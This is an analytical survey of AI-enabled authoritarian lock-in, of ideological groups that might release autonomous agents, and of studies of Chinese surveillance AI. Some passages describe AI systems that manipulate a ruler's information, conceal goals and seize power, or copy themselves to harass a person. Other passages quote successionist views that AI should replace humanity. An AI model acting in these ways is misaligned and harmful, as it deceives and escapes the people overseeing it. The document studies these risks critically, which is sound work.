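### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower danger that doesn't require a plot. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and the paper traces many of the benefits of modern government to this need. A government whose economy depends on skilled labour has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments' need to invest in education helped bring about democracy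 two generations later.

If AI comes to do most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. The closest existing comparison is rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources. Because these governments tax their citizens little, the citizens engage less in politics, and the governments can use the oil or similar income to keep the elite and the army loyal. A ruler with automated forces would not need to pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal, as oil-rich rulers still do.

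The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that governments with AI income would stop listening to their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government's dependence on its citizens hasn't always protected them, either. Stalin's government needed the peasants' grain and took it by force while millions starved. Citizens would therefore lose most in places where their labour and taxes had won them some influence, including autocracies that still hold contested elections.

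Many authoritarian governments also have no large AI companies to tax. If foreign AI replaces their workers, the profits will go abroad and the treasury will shrink. Such a government might care less about its citizens but still be weaker, because it would depend on foreign suppliers instead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an extreme version in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would have very serious consequences.

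### The case for a regime that never ends

Totalitarian regimes, which try to bring the whole of life under the state's control, have mostly been short-lived. In a 2005 Econlib post about his essay on the totalitarian threat, Caplan asks whether their short lives were inherent or a lucky accident. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before losing a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao died.

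In two of these three cases, the change followed a leader's death. A regime could try to pick successors who will change nothing, but Caplan argues that as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. He concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger is movement towards a world government.

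Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a ruler leave his aims to AI systems that had spent years learning how he wanted them applied. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The systems wouldn't age, and with copies in many places they would survive a bombing or an earthquake.

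Comparing copies can also correct errors. Suppose each copy of a stored instruction has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, and the errors are independent. The majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% of the time with five.

An instruction is easier to preserve than its interpretation. AI systems that continue to learn might gradually interpret their orders differently, and a majority vote among them won't help if they all change in the same direction. For difficult decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system, telling it only what it needs to know and letting it decide. A very conservative regime could also halt technological progress to avoid situations that its founder's values don't cover. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift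 if it wanted to. But they argue mainly that this would be feasible once AGI exists, and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

AGI could also prevent defection, because automated security forces that shared the regime's goals would not launch a coup or stand aside for one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a dictator's death has often given people a chance to bring down a regime, and that AI systems would provide fewer such chances because they are hard to kill.

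Solving succession alone would achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. This fits Svolik's finding that insiders removed most of the dictators who fell. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a regime would have to remove all the dangers together. Suppose that each year a regime has a 5% chance of falling to insiders, a 2% chance of changing course because its ruler dies and a 1% chance of defeat from outside.

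| Dangers that AI removes | Average time before the regime falls or changes |
|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| The ruler's death | 17 years |
| Insiders | 34 years |
| Both | 100 years |

Even the last of these regimes is far from permanent. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a combined risk of falling below about 0.07% a year. AI that made coups rarer would make dictatorships last longer, but it would have to remove almost every danger at once, including foreign ones, to produce lock-in.

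### What an automated regime would still depend on

Robots need chips, spare parts, electricity and people who can repair them. A ruler who replaces 100,000 soldiers with machines might come to depend on a few hundred engineers. They would be easier to watch and to pay than an army, but each could do more damage than a single soldier. Svolik's warning about armies also applies to the engineers, because people who can turn the machines on the opposition can also turn them on the ruler.

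Davidson and colleagues expect AI eventually to design and manufacture weapons without human involvement. A ruler would then no longer need the engineers, but until then they would have a great deal of power over the ruler. A country that imports its chips would also depend on foreign governments.

Rival states are a bigger obstacle to lock-in. They can invade, arm rebels, shelter exiles or show people that life is better elsewhere. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, therefore treats domination of a substantial part of the world as a separate requirement for lock-in. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could give one country such dominance. Even without such dominance, a regime could still last a long time. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years with hostile, richer countries nearby.

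The ruler might also become dependent on the AI itself. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes this argument in *Nexus* (2024), using the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the information that reached him. This gave Sejanus much of the emperor's power. In Harari's modern version, a surveillance system warns a dictator one night that his defence minister is planning a coup, and asks for permission to kill the minister. The dictator can't check the story. If he trusts the system, he becomes its puppet, but if he trusts the minister, he may become the minister's. Harari thinks an AI system could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one suspicious person.

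*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people partly through fear of punishment, but AI agents have no fear to exploit, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave many citizens out of work and angry.

A robot isn't afraid of prison, but it also has no relatives in the crowd and no conscience that might lead it to refuse an order. Whether it obeys will depend on how reliably its developers can make it follow instructions, including in situations they never tested. Nobody can yet guarantee that it will, and a ruler who punishes engineers for bad news is less likely to hear about faults.

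Davidson and colleagues point out that unreliable AI could still help someone take power. A coup that relied on an AI system that concealed its own goals might succeed for a while, until the system seized power for itself. The dictator's subjects would still not regain control of their country.

### How likely people think it is

The few published estimates rest largely on intuition. One comes from Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent extreme suffering in the long-term future. Martin rates stable totalitarianism, meaning a regime that spreads across the world and that nobody can change, as low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity.

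Martin also scores individual scenarios out of 10 for plausibility and severity. A severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe, the irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential. A scenario in which China gains a decisive lead in AI and conquers the world gets 2 for plausibility and 6 for severity. He doubts that one country could get so far ahead, because technology spreads and rivals catch up. A scenario in which a coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through propaganda and economic pressure gets 3 and 5, partly because nobody has shown that AI persuasion can override people's interests on that scale. He also considers the economic argument that a state which no longer needs its citizens will stop heeding them, but he thinks this could not by itself produce such extreme centralisation.

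Martin says the scores reflect initial intuition and judgement, not rigorous evidence. His report draws on a 2019 survey by Clarke and colleagues, in which researchers estimated the probability of five kinds of AI catastrophe. The survey gives his rating little support, because totalitarianism was not one of the five. Martin created that category to cover some of the answers respondents gave under "Other". Respondents assigned "Other" a median probability of 20%, and their median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7.

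80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. A totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself indefinitely, and the chance of all three is much smaller than the chance of any one. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand.

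These figures don't measure how likely AI is to end an existing dictator's dependence on his army. Martin considers a mild increase in authoritarianism more plausible than a permanent world regime. Even without conquering the world, a dictator would become much harder to remove if he had enough obedient machines to make his officers think a mutiny would fail.

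## The argument that ideological groups could build or release autonomous AI

An ideological group that wanted to do great damage with AI would only need to release one capable AI agent, and it might not mind losing control of the agent afterwards. The argument that somebody will do this is partly that people already have motives for it, and partly that the more groups are able to try, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back.

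### Four motives

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest four reasons people might release a dangerous AI agent: they want to cause destruction, believe AI should succeed humanity, oppose all limits on AI, or are convinced that AIs deserve freedom.

They expect that some of the people who want destruction will have lost their livelihoods to AI and want revenge. They also note that psychopaths and sociopaths make up about 3% of the population. That figure is a poor guide to the danger, because it would mean about 250 million people worldwide, almost none of whom ever try to kill large numbers of strangers.

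In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine how the wish to destroy humanity could spread. In their story, people compete in realistic simulated worlds to commit the worst atrocities. Destroying humanity becomes a common joke, and some players begin to mean it. They cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, as a sign that such wishes already exist. But that movement asks people to stop having children, so it mainly shows that someone can want humanity to end without wanting to kill anyone.

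The third motive is often called accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible without restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with three technologists who expect AI to succeed humanity, but that is a different belief. An investor may want fast progress because he expects AI to serve people, and someone who expects AI to succeed humanity may be in no hurry. The two beliefs sometimes go together. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) quotes the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, as saying that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

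Affection for AIs could convince people that AIs deserve freedom. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to form emotional bonds with chatbots, and some of those people to demand rights or autonomy for them. Someone with this motive would see releasing an agent as a rescue. A rescue can do harm that the rescuers don't intend. In 1998, activists trying to free mink released thousands from a fur farm in Hampshire, England, and the mink killed wildlife and pets.

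### Favouring succession is different from intending harm

The evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page is second-hand. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote, says that "humans will not remain the crown of creation" and finds this acceptable because humans are a tiny part of a universe that is growing more complex. Neither man calls for anyone to release autonomous AI in these remarks.

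Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, argues in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. His reasons are that nobody runs the world on behalf of all humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encourages people to be proud of this, but accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad and wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". A group that released an AI agent on an unwilling public would violate that condition.

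Some of Sutton's other remarks are harder to reconcile with concern for people alive today. In an exchange excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". In his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he also opposed central control of AI based on fear. These remarks could make someone feel justified in releasing an autonomous AI, but they don't show that Sutton wants anyone to do so.

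Less famous people hold the same range of attitudes. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to succeed humanity. He says that rule by AI is "not my preferred outcome" but still better than everyone dying. The market researcher Dan Faggella favours succession. He organised a New York symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, where he suggested that AI might carry consciousness much further into the universe than people can. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some people with such views explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to AI replacing humanity.

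It isn't always clear which attitude someone holds. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts up a computer. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people. The post doesn't mention what happens to the people.

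Émile Torres, a critic of these movements, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that even members who hope for coexistence would bring about human extinction, because superior beings would have no reason to keep humans who use up resources. If that prediction is right, the danger from releasing an autonomous AI doesn't depend much on what the releaser intended. But intentions still affect who would release one and what might stop them. Evidence that an agent would kill people should deter someone who wants AI to flourish alongside humanity, but it would encourage someone who wants destruction.

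### Bengio's account of a rogue AI made on purpose

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that the fastest way to get a rogue AI is for someone with the skills and means to build one on purpose. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Much writing about dangerous AI concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, but Bengio thinks building a rogue AI deliberately is a simpler route.

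His argument starts from two assumptions. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies learned and read far more than anyone can. He adds that developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and that users can state those goals in ordinary language. He concludes that once people know how to build a superintelligence, someone could build one and tell it to destroy humanity.

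In this account the AI does what its user asks, so better methods of making AI follow its developers' intentions would not remove the danger. A hostile developer could use the same methods or leave out the safe ones. As evidence that safeguards are weak, Bengio said that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

Bengio says that anger, hatred and psychosis already lead people to violence, but individuals rarely have the means to cause a catastrophe. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and a single bomb destroys a city or a region. A rogue AI could do wider damage, and a copy might cost very little. This part of the argument depends most on circumstances, because the method for building one has to become public and the hardware cheap enough for many people. Whoever builds superintelligence first may have it to themselves for some time before that. Bengio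 reports that some people see the danger as a reason for a world dictatorship that watches every citizen. He rejects this because he expects such a government to focus on keeping power. He would rather reduce the poverty, injustice and untreated mental illness that produce violent people.

A smaller version of the danger doesn't require superintelligence. FAI's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) tells an invented story about a jilted man who gives an agent his former partner's photos, fears and allergies, and tells it to terrorise her and copy itself. She moves house, and the agent works out her new address from a selfie. The man comes to regret it, but by then the agent is running on thousands of computers and he can't stop it. The story illustrates how someone could start something irreversible during a bad week, without a stable wish to do lasting harm.

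### Why the number of groups matters

Suppose that each of n groups has the same chance p of trying to release a dangerous agent in a given year, and that the groups decide independently. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance for each group | 100 groups | 1,000 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
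| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If each group has a 0.1% chance of making an attempt in a given year, 100 groups are unlikely to produce one this year, but 1,000 groups probably will. The chance also grows with time, so 100 groups would have a 63% chance of producing an attempt within ten years. Nobody has measured the 0.1% figure, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. Most attempts might also fail. If one in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a success among 1,000 groups would be about 1% a year.

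Assuming the groups are independent ignores that they read the same writers and can download the same models. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes how people who feel torn about building a dangerous technology may resolve the tension by adopting ideas that make humanity's replacement seem less tragic. If one such idea becomes popular, the chance of building or releasing autonomous AI will rise for many groups in the same year.

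For example, suppose 1,000 groups can do nothing in nine years out of ten because no suitable model is available. In the tenth year somebody publishes one, and each group then has a 1% chance of using it. The average chance is still 0.1% per group per year. But the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year is 10%, compared with 63% if the groups were independent, and the year a model is published would see about ten attempts. Treating the groups as independent would therefore overstate how many years have attempts and leave the authorities unprepared for ten in the same few months.

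Groups also react to each other. A success could inspire imitators, while a failed attempt could alert the authorities, who might then block that method for everyone. Some groups are also more dangerous than others. If 99 groups would never try and one has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one group succeeds is about the same as if 100 groups each had a 0.1% chance. In the first case, the police could watch the one dangerous group if they knew which it was.

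The same reasoning applies to carelessness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of several research teams that could each publish a powerful biology model. Even if most teams think the risk is too great, the model becomes public if one team disagrees and publishes it, so the outcome depends on the least cautious team.

### Attempts, success and severity

Counting groups says nothing about how much harm an attempt would do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard model that includes it:

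expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state groups attempt a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Expected harm is the product of the three, so doubling both the attempt rate and the success rate would quadruple it.

Kempkey and colleagues use the model to ask whether wars that don't pit great powers against each other, including civil wars and proxy wars, make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. They examine three routes: fighters can carry skills out of a war zone, AI can help people plan attacks, and AI can help separate groups coordinate. The table shows whether they expect each factor to rise in the near term and as AI advances.

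| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely, then unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Planning with AI | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Coordination through AI | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

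The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely", the lowest rating in the table, means a probability of roughly 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

War-zone skills mainly affect the success rate, because fighters learn things they can't download, such as how to use a drone while the other side is trying to stop it. Planning with AI also affects the number of attempts, because a chatbot can answer questions that a bomb-making manual can't, and the plotter doesn't have to confide in a human mentor who might be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues are more cautious about the effect on severity, since a group still has to obtain materials, build a device and get it to the target unnoticed.

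Kempkey and colleagues stress that the ratings show the direction of a change, not its size. "Highly likely" means they are confident the success rate will rise, but the rise could be tiny. Multiplying the ratings together does not give an estimate of harm. The ratings also all assume that armed groups get access to sufficiently capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues don't forecast when that will happen.

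The model covers attacks that people carry out, and it needs adapting for an agent that a group releases and leaves to act. An attempt would mean releasing the agent, and success would mean that the agent keeps pursuing its goal despite efforts to stop it. Severity would change most, because a bomb's size limits the harm it can do, while the harm from an agent that can copy itself has no such fixed limit. Kempkey and colleagues treat loss of control separately and do not rate it, because they consider the mechanisms too speculative.

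### Would a group want an agent it cannot control?

Most armed groups want something specific, such as territory or a change of government, and they want supporters to know who achieved it. An uncontrollable agent is badly suited to this because the group can't call it off in return for concessions, and it might harm the group's own followers. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, so they would lose a lot of support by killing indiscriminately. This objection is convincing for a movement that governs villages or hopes to win a peace settlement.

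The risk of losing control of an AI is a much weaker deterrent for a cult that wants the world to end, as Aum Shinrikyo did, or for an individual with no followers to lose. Someone who believes that AI should be free wouldn't see the loss of control as a drawback. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes one attempt at a religion of AI, Way of the Future, which reportedly aimed at the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Worship doesn't imply a plan to release anything, but a worshipper would have little apparent reason to insist on being able to shut the AI down.

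A group that does want control can also be wrong about whether it has it. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. Critch and Tsimerman class these deaths as intentional, following the legal doctrine that someone who means to kill one person is also a murderer if the act kills others. The scenario is fictional, but overconfidence is enough to cause this kind of miscalculation and is common in wars.

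### Money, computing power and discipline

Groups that would welcome such an agent are rarely rich or well organised. Training a leading model from scratch costs far more than almost any of them could raise, so "building" autonomous AI will usually mean adapting a model that someone else trained. Adapting a small open-weight model is cheap, but a group that wants to run a large one must find the hardware without revealing its plan. Kempkey and colleagues note that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because knowledge was seldom the only obstacle.

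AI agents could remove some of the other obstacles. Kempkey and colleagues cite laboratory systems that plan chemical syntheses, operate the equipment and refine the results, and agents that find weaknesses in software and break in. They also say that agents can't yet get round the screening of chemical purchases on their own or place a device inside a guarded building. A purely digital attack avoids both barriers and may also need fewer people, in which case discipline is less of a problem and fewer members might go to the police.

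An ideological faction inside an AI company would have fewer of these difficulties, since its members would already work with the best models and the hardware to run them. Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium on a successor to humanity. Their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the ideas discussed, or that any who did agree planned to act on them. Employees also work in view of their colleagues and under their employer's security controls. Still, estimates that assume ideological groups are as poor as sects and militias leave such people out.

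### Defenders with better AI

Governments and large companies can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and to detect and shut down hostile agents. They usually have better models and far more computing power than any ideological group. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a similar proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep well-behaved AIs ahead of badly behaved ones, and to use that lead to keep the badly behaved ones too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks developers are not on course to achieve this. It would require capping the pace of progress, and Zvi adds that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

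The value of a lead depends on how fast defenders can act on it. A software company can repair a flaw before an attacker's model is good enough to find it, though a hospital that never installs the repair stays exposed. A lead helps less against biological threats. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States population within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. A lead also offers little protection if the person releasing the agent works for the organisation that has the lead.

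### When one exception is enough

These objections are reasons to expect fewer attempts and a lower chance of success. The usual reply is that the risk may still be serious if a single success could do enough damage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose groups make 100 conventional attacks a year, a fifth succeed, and each success kills five people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Now suppose a group releases a dangerous AI agent once a century on average, 1% of these releases succeed, and each success kills 10 million people. The chance of such a disaster in any year is one in 10,000, but the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times that of the conventional attacks.

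The reply depends on the assumption that a successful release would kill 10 million people. If it killed 100,000 instead, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, a tenth of the toll from the conventional attacks. Whether an agent could kill either number depends on how long it could keep running while people tried to shut it down, and on what it could do in the physical world.

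## Statistical studies and survey experiments on state surveillance

Governments have been buying surveillance AI for more than a decade, and researchers can compare the records of those purchases with what happened afterwards. In contrast, estimates of how often someone might release an AI agent that kills thousands of people have to use invented figures, because nobody has done it yet.

The most direct test comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) conclude that police buy facial recognition after unrest, that it reduces later unrest, and that winning these contracts makes companies more innovative. If they are right, the regime and its AI industry strengthen each other. The claim that facial recognition reduces unrest matters most for the argument that surveillance secures a regime, but it has the weakest evidence of the three.

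### Unrest and police purchases in China

To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database built by software that reads news reports from around the world and classifies the events they describe. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats (such as boycott threats) in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to any of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

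Beraja and colleagues then tracked each prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province, from quarter to quarter. The police bought more facial recognition after quarters with more unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures spread around their average), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, but the standard deviation was 18.5 because a few places had far more unrest than the rest. An increase of about 18 events was therefore followed by roughly 0.7 of an extra contract.

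This pattern doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but can't be influenced by the police. If purchases also rise after quarters when the weather favoured unrest, the city's wealth is a much less likely explanation.

They took 18 weather measurements, from rainfall to visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The strongest predictor combined thunder with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. That makes sense, because a storm can only prevent a protest if people were planning one, which is more likely when there is unrest elsewhere. With this method the estimate rises to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure splits the data at random,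 and the result depends on the split. Over 100 runs with different random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, which is much closer to the estimate from the simple comparison.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new officers, and more of the recruits took desk jobs instead of patrolling. The hiring changes are modest evidence that AI lets a government manage with fewer police, but they don't show that it can do without soldiers it trusts to shoot.

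### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest

Police buy facial recognition where there is trouble, so the places that own the most of it might have the most protests even if it works well. To get round this, Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that normally favours unrest produced less of it where the police already owned more facial recognition. Leaving out the terms for place, time and local economy, their estimate is:

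unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × weather × AI

All three quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. "Weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "AI" is the police's stock of facial-recognition contracts up to the previous quarter. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than usual raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 events. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises unrest by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 13 events, which is about a quarter less.

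That figure is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a cut of about half. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the result is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

When the police had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no effect, which suggests that footage does little to prevent unrest unless something can search it. But in the same calculation, more AI and cameras are associated with more unrest in average weather. The police may have been buying both where unrest was already growing, which is the problem the weather method was meant to avoid.

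Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not close to random. A police force that buys facial recognition may be recruiting informers at the same time, and the informers, rather than the AI, may prevent the protests. Beraja and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest, so well-run, modern local government is probably not the explanation. Allowing for police hiring barely changed the estimate. None of these tests can detect a change in policing that leaves no public record, such as more visits to the homes of known troublemakers.

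The unrest counts also come from news reports, so if the police became better at keeping incidents out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest stayed the same. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This addresses censorship fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the possibility that witnesses who know they are being watched stop talking to reporters. Protests also make up only about a quarter of the events in the average prefecture and threats nearly half, so much of the recorded unrest did not involve a crowd.

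Even if the estimate is right, it covers one technology in one country before large language models were in wide use. It is evidence against the strongest version of the calibration dilemma, in which anger over false alarms cancels out whatever the police gain. But a regime with fewer local incidents can still face a national wave of protest. The demonstrations of November 2022 broke out in China two years after the data end, when the police had already bought a great deal of facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

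### What the contracts did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops that want to recognise visitors. In most versions of the comparison, companies gained less if their first contract came from a body outside the security services in a place with similar unrest.

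Data is a likely reason, because a police contract gives a company access to enormous amounts of street video, which it can also use to train products for other customers. Companies with these contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than those with contracts from other agencies, though very few exported. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts hurt companies without them.

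A count of products doesn't measure their quality, and most of them were probably small improvements. The software that sorted products by customer was right only 72% of the time, so the share of commercial products is uncertain. Still, the finding challenges the common hope that authoritarian governments stifle the innovation they need. Where repression creates demand for a technology and supplies the data to build it, a government may not have to give up innovation to keep repressing people.

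### Exports of surveillance AI

The same group then studied whether this technology spreads to other authoritarian governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, compiled from the sources behind a 2019 report by Feldstein, company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. The paper divides buyers into mature democracies and "autocracies and weak democracies". The second group includes every country scoring below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, so it is much broader than authoritarian governments in the strict sense.

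Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 surveillance AI deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. The two groups differ more in whom they buy from and when. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern.

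Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of such a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. In years of unrest, autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons, but not more American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technology. This suggests that they bought the AI for the same reason as the weapons, and it agrees with the finding that Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest.

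The evidence about what the purchases led to is weaker. Beraja and colleagues compared an index of how fair, peaceful and open elections were in 46 autocracies and weak democracies in 2005–2007 with the same index around 2020. The index fell further in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. They don't claim that the AI caused the decline. A government's decision to tighten control could lead it both to buy cameras and to harass the opposition. The decline was about as large where the AI came from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. The origin of the technology may therefore matter little once a government has decided to tighten control.

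Beraja and colleagues also looked at which countries later became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest, 1 did so, compared with 5 of the 23 others. This gap rests on only six countries. If purchases had nothing to do with democratisation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 11% of the time.

The data omit deals that neither side announced, and American companies may be more reluctant than Chinese ones to publicise sales to dictators. However, leaving out the United States made little difference to the comparison between China and other exporters. Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of the deals, so a citywide camera network and a small software licence can count the same.

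### Surveillance, arrests and public spending

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, predicts that digital surveillance will lead to more targeted arrests and less public spending. Xu considers a ruler who knows that some citizens are committed opponents but can't tell who they are. These opponents are dangerous mainly when more moderate citizens join them. The ruler can prevent this by keeping moderates content with clinics, pensions and farm support, which cost a lot because everyone receives them. If surveillance reveals the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

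He tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance project that reached different places at different times. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by the end of 2005, and about 280 finished later. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012.

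Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in counties that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any permanent difference between the two groups, such as one being richer. It assumes that without the system both groups would have followed the same trend.

| Outcome | Phase | Difference in counties with the system |
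|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | 4–12% higher |
| Welfare spending | First | 31 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending | First | 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | First | No clear difference |
| Known political prisoners | Second | About 0.1 more per county per year |
| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4% fewer |
| Numbers of school pupils | Second | No clear difference |

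Welfare spending still grew in counties with surveillance, but more slowly. The combined shortfall in welfare, agriculture and education spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so the counties weren't simply moving money from these areas to security.

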